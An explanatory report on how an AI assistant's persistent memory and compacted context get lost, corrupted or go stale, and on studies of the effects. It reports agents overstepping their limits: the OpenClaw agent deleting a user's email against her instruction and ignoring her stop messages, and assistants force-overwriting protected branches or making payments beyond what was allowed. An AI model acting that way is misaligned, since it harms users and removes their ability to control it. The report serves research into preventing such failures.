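# Keeping an AI assistant's persistent memory intact through system changes and accidents

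## What an assistant's memory consists of and how it gets damaged

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on text that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Many assistants now carry information from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences and instructions, facts about a project, past conversations and promises not yet kept. The software around the model keeps this information outside the model in a memory store, which the assistant can read in later sessions. Each item in the store is called a record. An assistant's behavior therefore depends partly on files or database rows, which can go missing, go out of date or be changed by mistake.

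### Why a model carries nothing over by itself

Talking to a model does not ordinarily change it. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", meaning the model works from the text in that request and retains nothing after it replies. A conversation feels continuous because the application sends the earlier messages again with every new one, or has OpenAI's servers do so. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for whole tasks. The usual assistant takes a task, calls its tools, answers and resets, losing whatever it found out along the way.

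Everything the model works from has to fit into its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. OpenAI measures the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and counts the model's reply and its intermediate reasoning against the same limit. The window empties when the session ends, while the memory store stays, but people easily mistake the window for memory because it behaves like memory within a session. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, starts every session with a fresh context window and then loads instructions and notes into it from files on disk.

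A long session can outgrow the context window before it ends. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary short enough to fit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason to compact, which is that replies get worse as a conversation grows. Compaction loses detail, and Anthropic lets developers write their own summarising prompt for cases where the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". OpenAI returns the compacted material in encrypted form, so a developer cannot simply read it to see what survived. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of memory designs, adds that a mistaken conclusion can survive compaction after the material it was based on has dropped out of the window.

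After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but a rule that the user only typed into the chat may be lost. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets a model keep files between conversations, recommends using compaction to keep the context window small, together with the memory store for whatever must survive the summary.

### One record, from writing to reading

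Take an office assistant at a small charity, whose memory store holds six records:

- a grant deadline: the application is due on 14 March;
- a colleague's allergy: peanuts, life-threatening;
- a standing instruction, which is a user's rule meant to hold until it is withdrawn: "ask before writing to donors";
- a commitment, which is something the assistant has told a user it will do or refrain from doing: it will send a report on the first of each month;
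- the address to which a supplier wants its payments sent;
- a saved procedure for the calendar tool, with the steps and field names that book a meeting.

The director mentioned the deadline in January, halfway through a long conversation about something else, and it was saved to the assistant's memory store. Four steps turn that remark into something the assistant can use in March.

The first step is writing, in which a model called the writer picks the remark out of the conversation history and saves it as a record. A careful system also processes what it saves. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) lists rejecting small talk, putting dates and names into a standard form, merging duplicates, and attaching the time and source of each record.

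The software then indexes the record. An embedding model, a separate and usually much smaller model, converts the record into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can search by similarity. It adds the embedding to the index, the collection of embeddings it searches to find records.

The software retrieves the record about the grant weeks later, when the director asks what has to be finished before a holiday. The embedding model converts the question into numbers too, and the software ranks the stored embeddings by how close they are to those numbers. The question can match the record without sharing any words with it. A vague question can still fail to find the right record. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble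 the question.

Finally, the model that later uses the records, called the reader, receives the question and the text of the closest matches in its context window, and answers. It doesn't receive the embeddings, which are used only to select those texts.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, put this path into two expressions, given here without their terms for size limits:

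S = Write(X; W, E)

answer = Read(q; S, R)

Here X is the history, W the writer, E the embedding model, S the resulting store, q the question and R the reader. Routine maintenance replaces W, E and R but leaves S in place, so a store can stop working even though nobody has changed it. The answer also becomes part of the history, as Du points out, and the writer makes new records from that history, so one bad record can produce others.

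Some assistants don't use embeddings. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests a list of the files in its memory directory, the application returns the names, and the model opens the ones that look relevant. The file names serve as the index, so a badly named file is as hard to find as a badly embedded one.

Each step can fail while the others work. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, checks in order whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether its critical details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the model used it correctly. Its example of a lost detail fits the charity's second record: "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports on one memory system tested on 20 invented users, where an automatic classifier sorted 90 failures by cause. In 43 the search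 missed a record, in 25 the writer had never saved the fact, in 12 an outdated record prevailed over the current one, and the remaining 10 were weak extractions or mix-ups between categories. The proportions would differ in another system, but these figures suggest that finding a record in the store does little to show that the memory works.

### Four formats

Goyal and Ray compare four ways of keeping the same history, and what a store can lose depends heavily on which one it uses.

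The simplest form of memory is raw history, the unedited log of conversations and actions from which other records are made. It keeps everything, including the exact wording. But the model has to read the whole log each time, which gets slower and more expensive as the log grows and becomes impossible once it outgrows the context window. Raw history also keeps contradictions. If the charity's director sets a rule in March and reverses it in June, both statements remain in the log and the model has to work out which one holds.

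Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches stored text for passages relevant to a request and gives them to the model along with the request. The system splits the raw history into passages and indexes them. This preserves the original wording, and reading it takes little compute, but the assistant depends on the search to find the right passages. AAIF notes that similarity search can return related text but miss the exact item, and that file names, version numbers and error codes often need a keyword search as well.

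Notes are short summaries of the raw history. A model writes them in ordinary language, so a person can read them. The model may record a deadline, for example, in full, shorten it, merge it into another note or leave it out. If it leaves a fact out, later readers cannot recover that fact from the notes alone.

Structured records follow a schema, an agreed set of fields, types and meanings. The charity's deadline might be stored in three fields, as "grant application", "due date" and "14 March". Software can query such records exactly, for instance to find everything due this month. But a fixed schema can hold only the kinds of fact its designers foresaw, so it may have no field for an instruction like "Ask before writing to donors, except the two who sit on the board".

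Notes and structured records are thus written by a model, while raw history and RAG passages preserve the source text. This difference matters most when someone wants to recover the original after something has gone wrong. Experiments on replacing models, discussed later, support this.

Real products mix the formats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes past chats, a separate list of saved memories, and a continually updated summary that may leave out details. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics and can search old chats using RAG. Mixing formats gives some protection, because a fact missing from one place may survive in another, but it also allows copies of the same fact to conflict. For example, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete the saved memory made from it.

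### Kinds of damage

People can also damage a memory store deliberately, for instance by planting false records through a web page that the assistant reads, but this report covers accidents and system changes.

The simplest kind of damage is loss, where the record is no longer there. Claude Code keeps the notes it writes for itself on one machine, so a user who moves to a new laptop without copying the folder starts with none. Corruption leaves a record in place but makes it wrong. Garg and colleagues test for a common form of corruption, in which the system writing the record drops a condition. For example, a character who "draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation" is recorded as someone who draws elaborate maps.

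A stale record was correct when it was written but no longer is. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Boston in March and moving to Seattle in June, and who later asks for food nearby and gets suggestions for Boston. The old record is unchanged and still matches the question well. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general point that outdated knowledge stays relevant in meaning after it has become false, so a search keeps returning it.

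Records gradually lose nuance as a model summarises its own summaries, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls semantic drift. In Du's hypothetical example, an assistant handles 50 exchanges a day and condenses its history as it goes, so after a week 350 exchanges have passed through at least three rounds of summary. A rule from the first day, "never call the production database directly", may survive the first round and vanish by the third. The example is not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because a rule stated once carries little weight in a summary of what usually happens. Each rewrite can look reasonable on its own, which makes drift harder to spot than a single corrupt entry.

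An index can also stop matching its queries. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) explains that changing the embedding model can alter every embedding in a collection even though the stored items stay the same. The new embeddings belong to a different space, so distances between old and new embeddings mean little. The database may not report an error. Goyal and Ray used two versions of one embedding model that both produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so old and new embeddings fit into the same index.

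Finally, schema drift happens when the schema, or the way software reads it, changes but old records are not updated to match. Du gives the example of a saved procedure for using an outside tool, which becomes invalid when the tool's maker updates the tool's interface. Du considers version tracking essential for such records but finds that few systems have it.

Any of these can strike any record. The table pairs each kind of damage with one of the charity's six.

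| Kind of damage | Record | What happens to it | What the assistant then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The monthly report | After an outage, staff restore a backup older than the promise | Sends nothing on the first of the month |
| Corruption | The grant deadline | The writer confuses it with another grant and changes 14 March to 14 May | Schedules the work two months late |
| Staleness | The supplier's payment address | The supplier moves and the record stays the same | Sends the payment to the old address |
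| Wear from rewriting | The colleague's allergy | "Life-threatening peanut allergy" becomes "peanut allergy", then "has dietary needs" | Orders a lunch with satay sauce |
| Index mismatch | "Ask before writing to donors" | The text is intact, but searches with a new embedding model miss it | Writes to a donor without asking |
| Schema drift | The calendar procedure | The tool renames its field for guests, and the procedure still fills in the old one | Books the meeting and invites nobody |

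### Loud and silent failures

All six of these cases can happen without the assistant receiving an error. A loud failure produces an error that the model or an engineer can react to. For example, when a model asks Anthropic's memory tool for a missing file, the recommended reply is that the path does not exist, and when it tries to edit a sentence that is not in the file, the reply is that no replacement took place. A silent failure produces no error and returns something that looks normal. Goyal and Ray describe how, after a faulty migration (the move of a memory store to a new model, embedding model or schema), the system starts and the database returns results, but the answers get worse.

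Similarity search tends to hide the loss of a record because it simply returns the few highest-ranked records it has. If the right record is gone, the next best ones are returned instead, unless someone has set a minimum score. Outdated records are even harder to notice, because every component is working correctly.

The same memory failure can produce an error or go unreported, depending on how the software is written. Claude Code reads only one field, "paths", in the header of a rule file and ignores any other without an error. If the header is malformed, it loads the rule as though it had no header, so a rule meant for a few files applies to all of them, and the parsing error appears only in a debugging mode. Claude Code also loads no more than the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its notes at the start of a session. When the model writes past that limit, the software saves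 the text but does return an error with an instruction to shorten the file, because the excess will not load next time.

Anthropic's documentation specifies that a first look into an empty memory directory is not an error, which is sensible, since every new user starts with one. But if an accident wipes the charity's store and leaves an empty directory behind, the model gets the same reply as it would for a new user and cannot tell from it that anything was lost.

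Tests can also miss silent damage. In *Fortunate Recall*, a memory system called MemoryOS passed a check for outdated facts on 23 questions about plans that users had withdrawn. In 22 of them, it passed because layers of summarising had replaced the specific plans with generic text, in which the judge found nothing outdated but which was also useless.

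## How wrong and missing records change what an assistant does

To find out whether a damaged record changes an assistant's behavior, researchers have to change only that record. Otherwise, a hard task or a weak model could explain a failure just as well. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on coding assistants, which edit software and run commands for a developer. Coding suits such tests because a program can check whether the assistant finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule along the way.

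### One record changed at a time

Peng and colleagues built 150 executable coding tasks. In 125 of them the right response was to perform an operation, and in the other 25 it was to stop. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and planned each task from the request and its stored records. The researchers compared three versions of each task, with the key record correct, made wrong, or removed. The other records, the request, the starting files and the scoring stayed the same.

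In one example, an assistant's memory store has a record that a branch, a separate line of work in a software project, is unprotected, so developers may overwrite its history. The project has since protected the branch. Relying on the outdated record, the assistant proposes to overwrite the branch by force, which the project now forbids. It should have opened a pull request, a proposed change that others review first.

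| Key record | Correct outcomes (150 tasks) | Operations completed (125 tasks) | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

One wrong record cut the number of completed operations from 96 to 34 and raised the number of runs with unsafe actions from 0 to 64. Results hardly changed on the 25 tasks that called for stopping, and the assistant handled at least 24 of them correctly in every version. So almost all the harm came in tasks where the assistant had legitimate work to do and did it the wrong way.

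These percentages come from tasks that the researchers designed so that the record would matter. To see whether the pattern also occurs in real work, Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding assistants. A model searched them for cases where the assistant kept acting on an earlier fact despite evidence against it, with a visible consequence. It proposed 60 cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by the user and unsafe changes to code.

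The 40 chains are candidates and do not establish a 40% failure rate. A model did the labelling, and most of the sessions came from one family of assistants. Auditors also cannot replay a past session with the fact corrected, so an audit gives much weaker evidence about causes than the controlled test.

### Why deleting a bad record does not restore the work

Removing the wrong record reduced the unsafe runs from 64 to 14, but it raised the completed operations only from 34 to 44. Deleting a wrong record removes a false premise but doesn't supply the true one the assistant needs. If the charity deletes an outdated payment address, its assistant stops paying the old account but still has no record of where the supplier wants the money sent.

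*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) compared a wrong memory with an empty one more directly. Models added up a shopping bill after reading a false subtotal, for example that the pens came to $27, and so got a wrong total. A fresh session then received a message that the pens subtotal was wrong, along with either a note containing the wrong total or a blank note. Neither note contained the prices, so no model could work out the right answer, and the sensible response was to decline.

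Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 declined to answer every time when the note was blank, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%. Of the eight models Kwon tested, four gave more wrong answers with the wrong note than with the blank one. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

But those four could decline only because they were answering in free text. Kwon reran the test with a reply form that had a required number field, like the forms in many software tools, and the same models entered the old wrong total in 72% to 100% of runs. When the note was blank, they never entered that total, though they often entered a different number. In a customer-service test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always passed the case to a human when they had that option. Without it, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of runs and Opus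 4.8 in 4%.

Corrupted records tend to cause wrong actions, while missing records tend to leave work unfinished. Corruption is usually more dangerous, but loss is not reliably safe, because a model that has to act without the information it needs may guess. Peng and colleagues recorded 14 unsafe runs with the record gone, and the smallest model in Kwon's customer-service test took a wrong action 92% of the time when its memory was empty.

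Deleting a bad record also doesn't undo what it has already caused. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* that claims and further records derived from a bad record stay active after someone deletes the original. The consequences may also lie outside the memory store, such as a sent payment or a changed file.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of correcting the record of a mistake without fixing the mistake itself. They froze 319 tasks at a point where an assistant had saved a wrong value, edited the history of the task, and let another model take over. When they left the error visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of the next items right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content.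 When they rewrote the history to show the assistant saving the right value, while the wrong one was still in place, the new model scored 44%, compared with 50% with the untouched history.

A likely explanation is that the tidied history made unfinished work look finished, though the two edits also differed in who appeared to be speaking. The experiment used the log of a single task, not a long-term memory store, but anyone correcting a memory store must also choose between overwriting an error and recording that it happened.

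### Correcting the record before the assistant acts

StateWise is the name of the repair procedure that Peng and colleagues built. It steps in after the assistant has proposed an action but before anything happens, and it starts by working out which records the proposal depends on. The researchers call a record decision-critical if changing or removing it changes the proposed action while everything else that goes into the plan stays the same. In symbols, a record r is decision-critical when

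P(T, I(S, r)) ≠ P(T, S)

Here T is the task, S is the set of records the search returned, and I(S, r) is S with only record r changed or removed. P is the planner, the model that proposes an action given a task and its records.

The definition separates influence from relevance. A search may return ten records about a branch when only one affects what the assistant does to it. The definition also covers both true and false records, since a correct record can affect the action as much as a wrong one. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a single comparison can mislead. StateWise therefore also keeps doubtful records for checking when the action could have serious consequences.

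The procedure then works as follows:

1. StateWise changes or removes each candidate record in turn, has the planner plan again, and compares the new proposal with the original one.
2. It checks whether each influential record still holds. It looks at the record's source, age and scope and at any conflicting evidence. If these don't settle the matter, it reads the current state of the software, or asks the developer a specific question about things only the developer can know, such as what they intend.
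3. It writes each confirmed correction to the memory store, only for the branch or project that the evidence covers, and keeps the old record and the evidence alongside it.
4. The planner makes a new plan from the corrected store, and a separate check compares that plan with the verified records, the safety rules and the assistant's permissions. If a record the action needs is still in doubt, StateWise stops.

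This procedure produced correct outcomes in 93.3% of the 150 tasks when it started from the corrupted records, with no unsafe actions. The ordinary assistant reached only 80.7% with correct records, so restoring the correct value can't explain the whole gain. The extra planning and the simulated developer's answers probably helped too. StateWise reached 88.7% on another 150 wrong-record tasks, a larger share of which called for stopping. It scored between 80.0% and 94.4% on 20 other tasks with four different models as planner.

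Peng and colleagues also removed one part of the procedure at a time. The assistant completed none of the 125 operations when they removed either the step that determines whether a record is correct or the step that saves the correction. Removing the final safety check lowered performance by only 2.7 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the true value and saving it in the memory store.

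This also explains why a more familiar safeguard, asking the user to approve each action, had poor results. It prevented every unsafe action, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, slightly fewer than with no safeguard. The assistant completed 29 of the 125 operations, or 37 when it also explained its reasons. When the user refuses the forced overwrite, the assistant does not learn that the branch is now protected. The false record stays in the store, and the next task starts from the same premise. Real people might also block less harm than the simulated developer did, because someone who sees many approval requests can start accepting them by habit.

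A general reminder to inspect the current workspace and refresh its information did little better. The assistant followed the reminder in 105 of 150 runs. Only 42.0% of the outcomes were correct, and 15.3% of the runs still contained an unsafe action.

The benefit of saving the correction is clearest over several tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace after each task and keeping only the memory store. On the tasks after the first, the assistant succeeded in 1.0% with a wrong record, 0% with no record, 91.7% with a correct record, and 92.7% after a StateWise repair. These tasks evidently depended more on the record than those in the main test, where the assistant could still do about a third of the operations without it.

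### Why assistants often fail to notice

An assistant could in principle protect itself by noticing that a record doesn't fit with everything else it can see. The closest large experiment on this concerns tools, the outside programs an assistant calls to look something up or get something done. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials of 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Most trials introduced one fault: a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a field name it used to accept, or returned a plausible wrong value. A wrong value kept its normal format, but a number might be off by 20% to 60%, or a list might lack one item.

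When the tool returned an explicit error, the models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly, so some of the wrong values they seemed to detect were probably false alarms. These figures cover the 1,694 trials that remained after Kraishan excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred.

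The models detected the three kinds of explicit error at rates within one percentage point of each other, although each kind calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that the models react to the error message and much less to the content a tool returns.

Neither lengthy reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed course more often after a fault, but were no more likely to finish where a fault-free run would have. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, which is no real change.

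Kraishan tested tool results, not memory stores, so applying the finding to memory is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a wrong record, like a wrong tool result, reaches the model as ordinary text with no error message. The models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were old by late 2026, and newer ones may notice more errors. But wrong records may be harder to notice than wrong tool results, because a tool result arrives during a task, with fresh material to compare it with, while a record from an earlier session usually arrives without the conversation it came from.

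A small test in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) suggests that this surrounding material matters a great deal. The researchers altered notes that an assistant kept while answering research questions from the web. When they changed the plan just after the assistant wrote it, the assistant followed the altered plan to the end. When they changed an established fact a few steps later, the assistant often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context window. After a reset that cleared the window and left only the notes, it never recovered from a changed fact. The paper reports these observations without rates, but a new session puts an assistant in much the same position as a reset does, unless the assistant can go back to the raw history.

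### Correct records used wrongly

An assistant can also respond wrongly when its memory store contains the right information. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, searched for such cases by fuzzing, a testing method that feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs to find the ones that break it. Their tool changes one thing at a time, in either the question or the store. It may reword the question, ask about a different fact, or ask about something the store doesn't contain. In the store, it may update a fact, delete one, or edit something unrelated. It then checks whether the system responds as it should. For example, "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" and "Where does Emma live?" should lead to the same record.

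In 8,000 test runs per system on a public set of long conversations, a testing tool found on average 45 distinct failures in the memory system Mem0, 54 in MemOS, 62 in Graphiti and 73 in A-Mem. Changes to the question exposed more failures in Mem0, MemOS and A-Mem, while changes to the memory store exposed more in Graphiti, which keeps its records as a network of linked facts.

These numbers measure how many different failures a determined search can find, not how often users run into them. They also include cases in which the memory search ranked an outdated record above the current one, even if the final answer was correct. When Meng and colleagues hid the memory search results from their tool, it could still confirm failures from the answers alone, but could no longer determine whether the memory search had missed the record or the model had misused it.

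An assistant can also find the right record and apply it too broadly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had assistants do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. They then gave the same models the memory of these chores in new sessions with much higher stakes, such as a large payment run to an unverified account. Without any memory, the models took an unsafe action in under 1% of runs. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took one in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Although all the chores involved coding, the effect was about as strong in everyday situations as in coding.

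Part of this problem arises when the notes are written. On a five-level scale, 93% of 599 notes were rated broader than what the user had said. But accurate notes wouldn't have removed the problem. When the models received the full transcript of the earlier session, with the user's exact words and the trivial task they referred to, they still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. A note's breadth also didn't reliably predict how much harm it did, so a person checking the memory store for errors could not have told which notes were dangerous.

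Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that clearly fell outside what the user had allowed, and they loaded the memory automatically in every session. In a deployed product, a memory search might not return a note about file deletion when the user asks the assistant to make a payment. The rates therefore describe what happens once the record is in the model's context.

### Ordinary conversation

Most of these experiments end in something a program can score, such as a changed file or a wrong number, but conversations often don't. If an assistant recommends a restaurant based on a wrong record, there may be no correct answer to compare it with, and the user may correct the mistake in the next message or never find out. Many stored records are also irrelevant to a given reply, but Peng and colleagues picked relevant ones, so their 42.7% rate of unsafe runs is a poor guide to how often a wrong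 record spoils a conversation. They also damaged one record at a time, while a real store may contain a second, correct copy, or several that disagree.

There is less evidence from conversations, but it shows a similar contrast between corruption and loss to the one in the coding tasks, with milder consequences. In *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), adding records that looked relevant but were wrong for the question made replies less accurate and less relevant, while leaving out the record with the answer made the assistant more likely to hedge or decline.

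Conversations can also produce false records, because the history contains the assistant's words along with the user's. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport would expire, but the memory system saved the suggestion as the user's preference. In another case, an assistant offered to book campsites automatically whenever places became available, and the user never agreed. When the researchers added only that suggestion to memory, all three assistants in the test went ahead with a booking. These are single cases, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how common it is.

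*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a record affects everyday advice. It uses 100 questions about ordinary decisions, many involving health, money or safety, each with a list of points that a good answer must include. Cahyono added one line to the assistant's memory, that the user "prefers short, simple answers", and compared the replies with those given without it. With the line added, all five models left out essential points more often. The share of answers missing essential points rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

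The record in this test is accurate, and a short answer can still include a warning. When asked where to put a generator, the same Gemini model once fitted the advice to keep it at a distance into 23 words. Models also wrote the questions and graded the answers, and one person reviewed the questions, so the exact figures call for some caution. But among the answers that left out an essential point because of this line or despite it, between 78% and 96% gave no sign that anything was missing, so the user had no cue to correct them.

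## How promises and standing instructions are lost

An assistant often loses rules and promises before saving them to memory. Suppose a charity's director types "ask before writing to donors" into a chat and the assistant agrees. That line of conversation may be the only copy of the rule. If the conversation is later compacted and the summary omits that line, the memory store is intact and no error appears, but the assistant behaves as though the director had never said it.

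### Why rules go before facts

A user usually states a rule once, and it may not matter until weeks later. For example, a model summarising a long conversation halfway through a grant application needs the deadline to plan its next step, but not the user's rule about donors. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that summaries drop rules first because an assistant can continue a task without them, even though it needs them to do the task correctly.

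Facts also tend to have copies elsewhere. A coding assistant that loses track of what it has written can reopen the files, and the grant deadline is on the funder's website. The donor rule comes only from what the director said, so the assistant has no other copy to check.

A missing fact is also easier to notice than a missing instruction. If someone asks when the application is due, an assistant without the deadline can tell that it doesn't know the answer, and it may look the date up or ask. An assistant without the donor rule can write and send the letter without noticing that anything is missing, and the task looks finished.

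### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she described how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, had started deleting her email. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old messages from some of her accounts when she gave it another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

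The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point. It then processed the inbox in bulk without showing her a plan. She sent four messages from her phone within about three minutes, but the agent kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it. Accounts of the damage vary. The agent later put the number of affected emails in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists only an attempt to delete, while Fortune (2026) quotes a conference speaker who believed the whole inbox was gone.

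Yue attributes this to compaction, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether she is right. Another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A dropped instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop.

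When the Meta executive asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her question had just repeated the rule, so the model could have given this answer whether or not the original instruction had survived.

The loss Yue describes happened in the working conversation, not in the memory store. The agent told her afterwards that it had now written the approval rule into its memory. If that was the first record of the rule outside the conversation, the software had nothing to reload after compaction.

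Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation to test whether compaction can cause this behavior. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and then sent phrases such as "keep going", none of which permitted deletion. The model deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

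The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the model deleted email in 2 of those. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was gone. These rates are rough, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each one five times, but the pattern fits Yue's explanation. The researchers used OpenClaw's summarising instructions, which include a section for the user's constraints and preferences, so having that section did not ensure that the summary kept the rule.

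### What summaries keep

For their main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form". They inserted each rule into the user's first message in 50 long conversations of each of three kinds: ordinary chats, sessions with tools, and long research tasks. This gave 750 instances of each kind for each summarising method. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the rule was still in the summary.

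On average 17% of the rules survived, but the rate varied widely. With OpenClaw's instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of them in the tool sessions and none in the chats. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research tasks and 7% in the chats, though the researchers tested it on longer conversations and fewer instances. They made each chat by joining more than a hundred shorter ones, so it changed subject far more often than most real conversations do.

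Inserted rules may be easier to lose than rules that belong to the work. The researchers therefore also collected 126 constraints that software developers had written into real bug reports and feature requests, and the sessions in which coding assistants worked on those reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

Rules stated later in the conversation were much more likely to survive compaction. In the tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Labelling a rule as important helped somewhat. So did repeating it, up to about 30 times, which is more than most users would do. Explicitly telling two models to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in the chats from 1% to 25% for one and from 3% to 38% for the other.

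Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction also makes assistants perform worse. They ran four models on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They varied how often compaction happened by forcing it at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same however often the software compacted their work. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers when compaction came early. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled enough of its window for its results to be informative, and results on the training task varied too much to support a conclusion.

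The summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. In the program-rebuilding task, the assistant was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet, or build its version around the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth about two, although the summarising instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last, so a rule that has been left out cannot return. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. These losses did not explain cheating in the experiment, because the assistants that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

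Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real users' sessions mentioned in the previous section. A model found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of them survived it. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, about six times the rate.

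One study found that at most 28.6% of constraints were kept in real coding sessions, while the other found 81%. Part of the gap comes from what they counted as a constraint. More than a third of the constraints from SWE-chat were feature requirements, which a summary needs anyway. But about three quarters of the rest also survived, so the definition can't explain most of the gap.

The model that writes the summary probably explains more of the difference between the two results. Wang and colleagues tested their 126 real constraints mostly with fairly small open-weight models, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. In the program-rebuilding task, the share of rules lost per summary ranged from 17% for Opus 4.6 to 91% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is wide enough to include both results. Nobody has run the two sets of sessions through the same summariser, so this remains an inference.

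Both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the least likely to survive. Because most benchmarks score the finished product, a team can change its compaction settings, see no drop in its test scores, and miss that the assistant no longer has those instructions.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

An assistant that has lost a rule might still follow it by chance, or because its training encourages the same behavior. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often such an assistant breaks the rule. Seven models each received a rule, worked through a series of routine tasks, and were then asked to do something the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. The request was the same with and without compaction.

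No model broke the rule while it was in view. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which raises the rate. In a separate test, cutting the permitted length from 300 words to 15 increased violations from 7% to 28%. Chen also had three other models judge 81 of the compacted runs. The assistant broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary had kept it, and in 40% of the 63 where the summary had lost it.

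Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to break these norms even without being told. The charity's donor rule is also specific to one organisation, and nothing in a model's training would suggest that this director wants to see letters first. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

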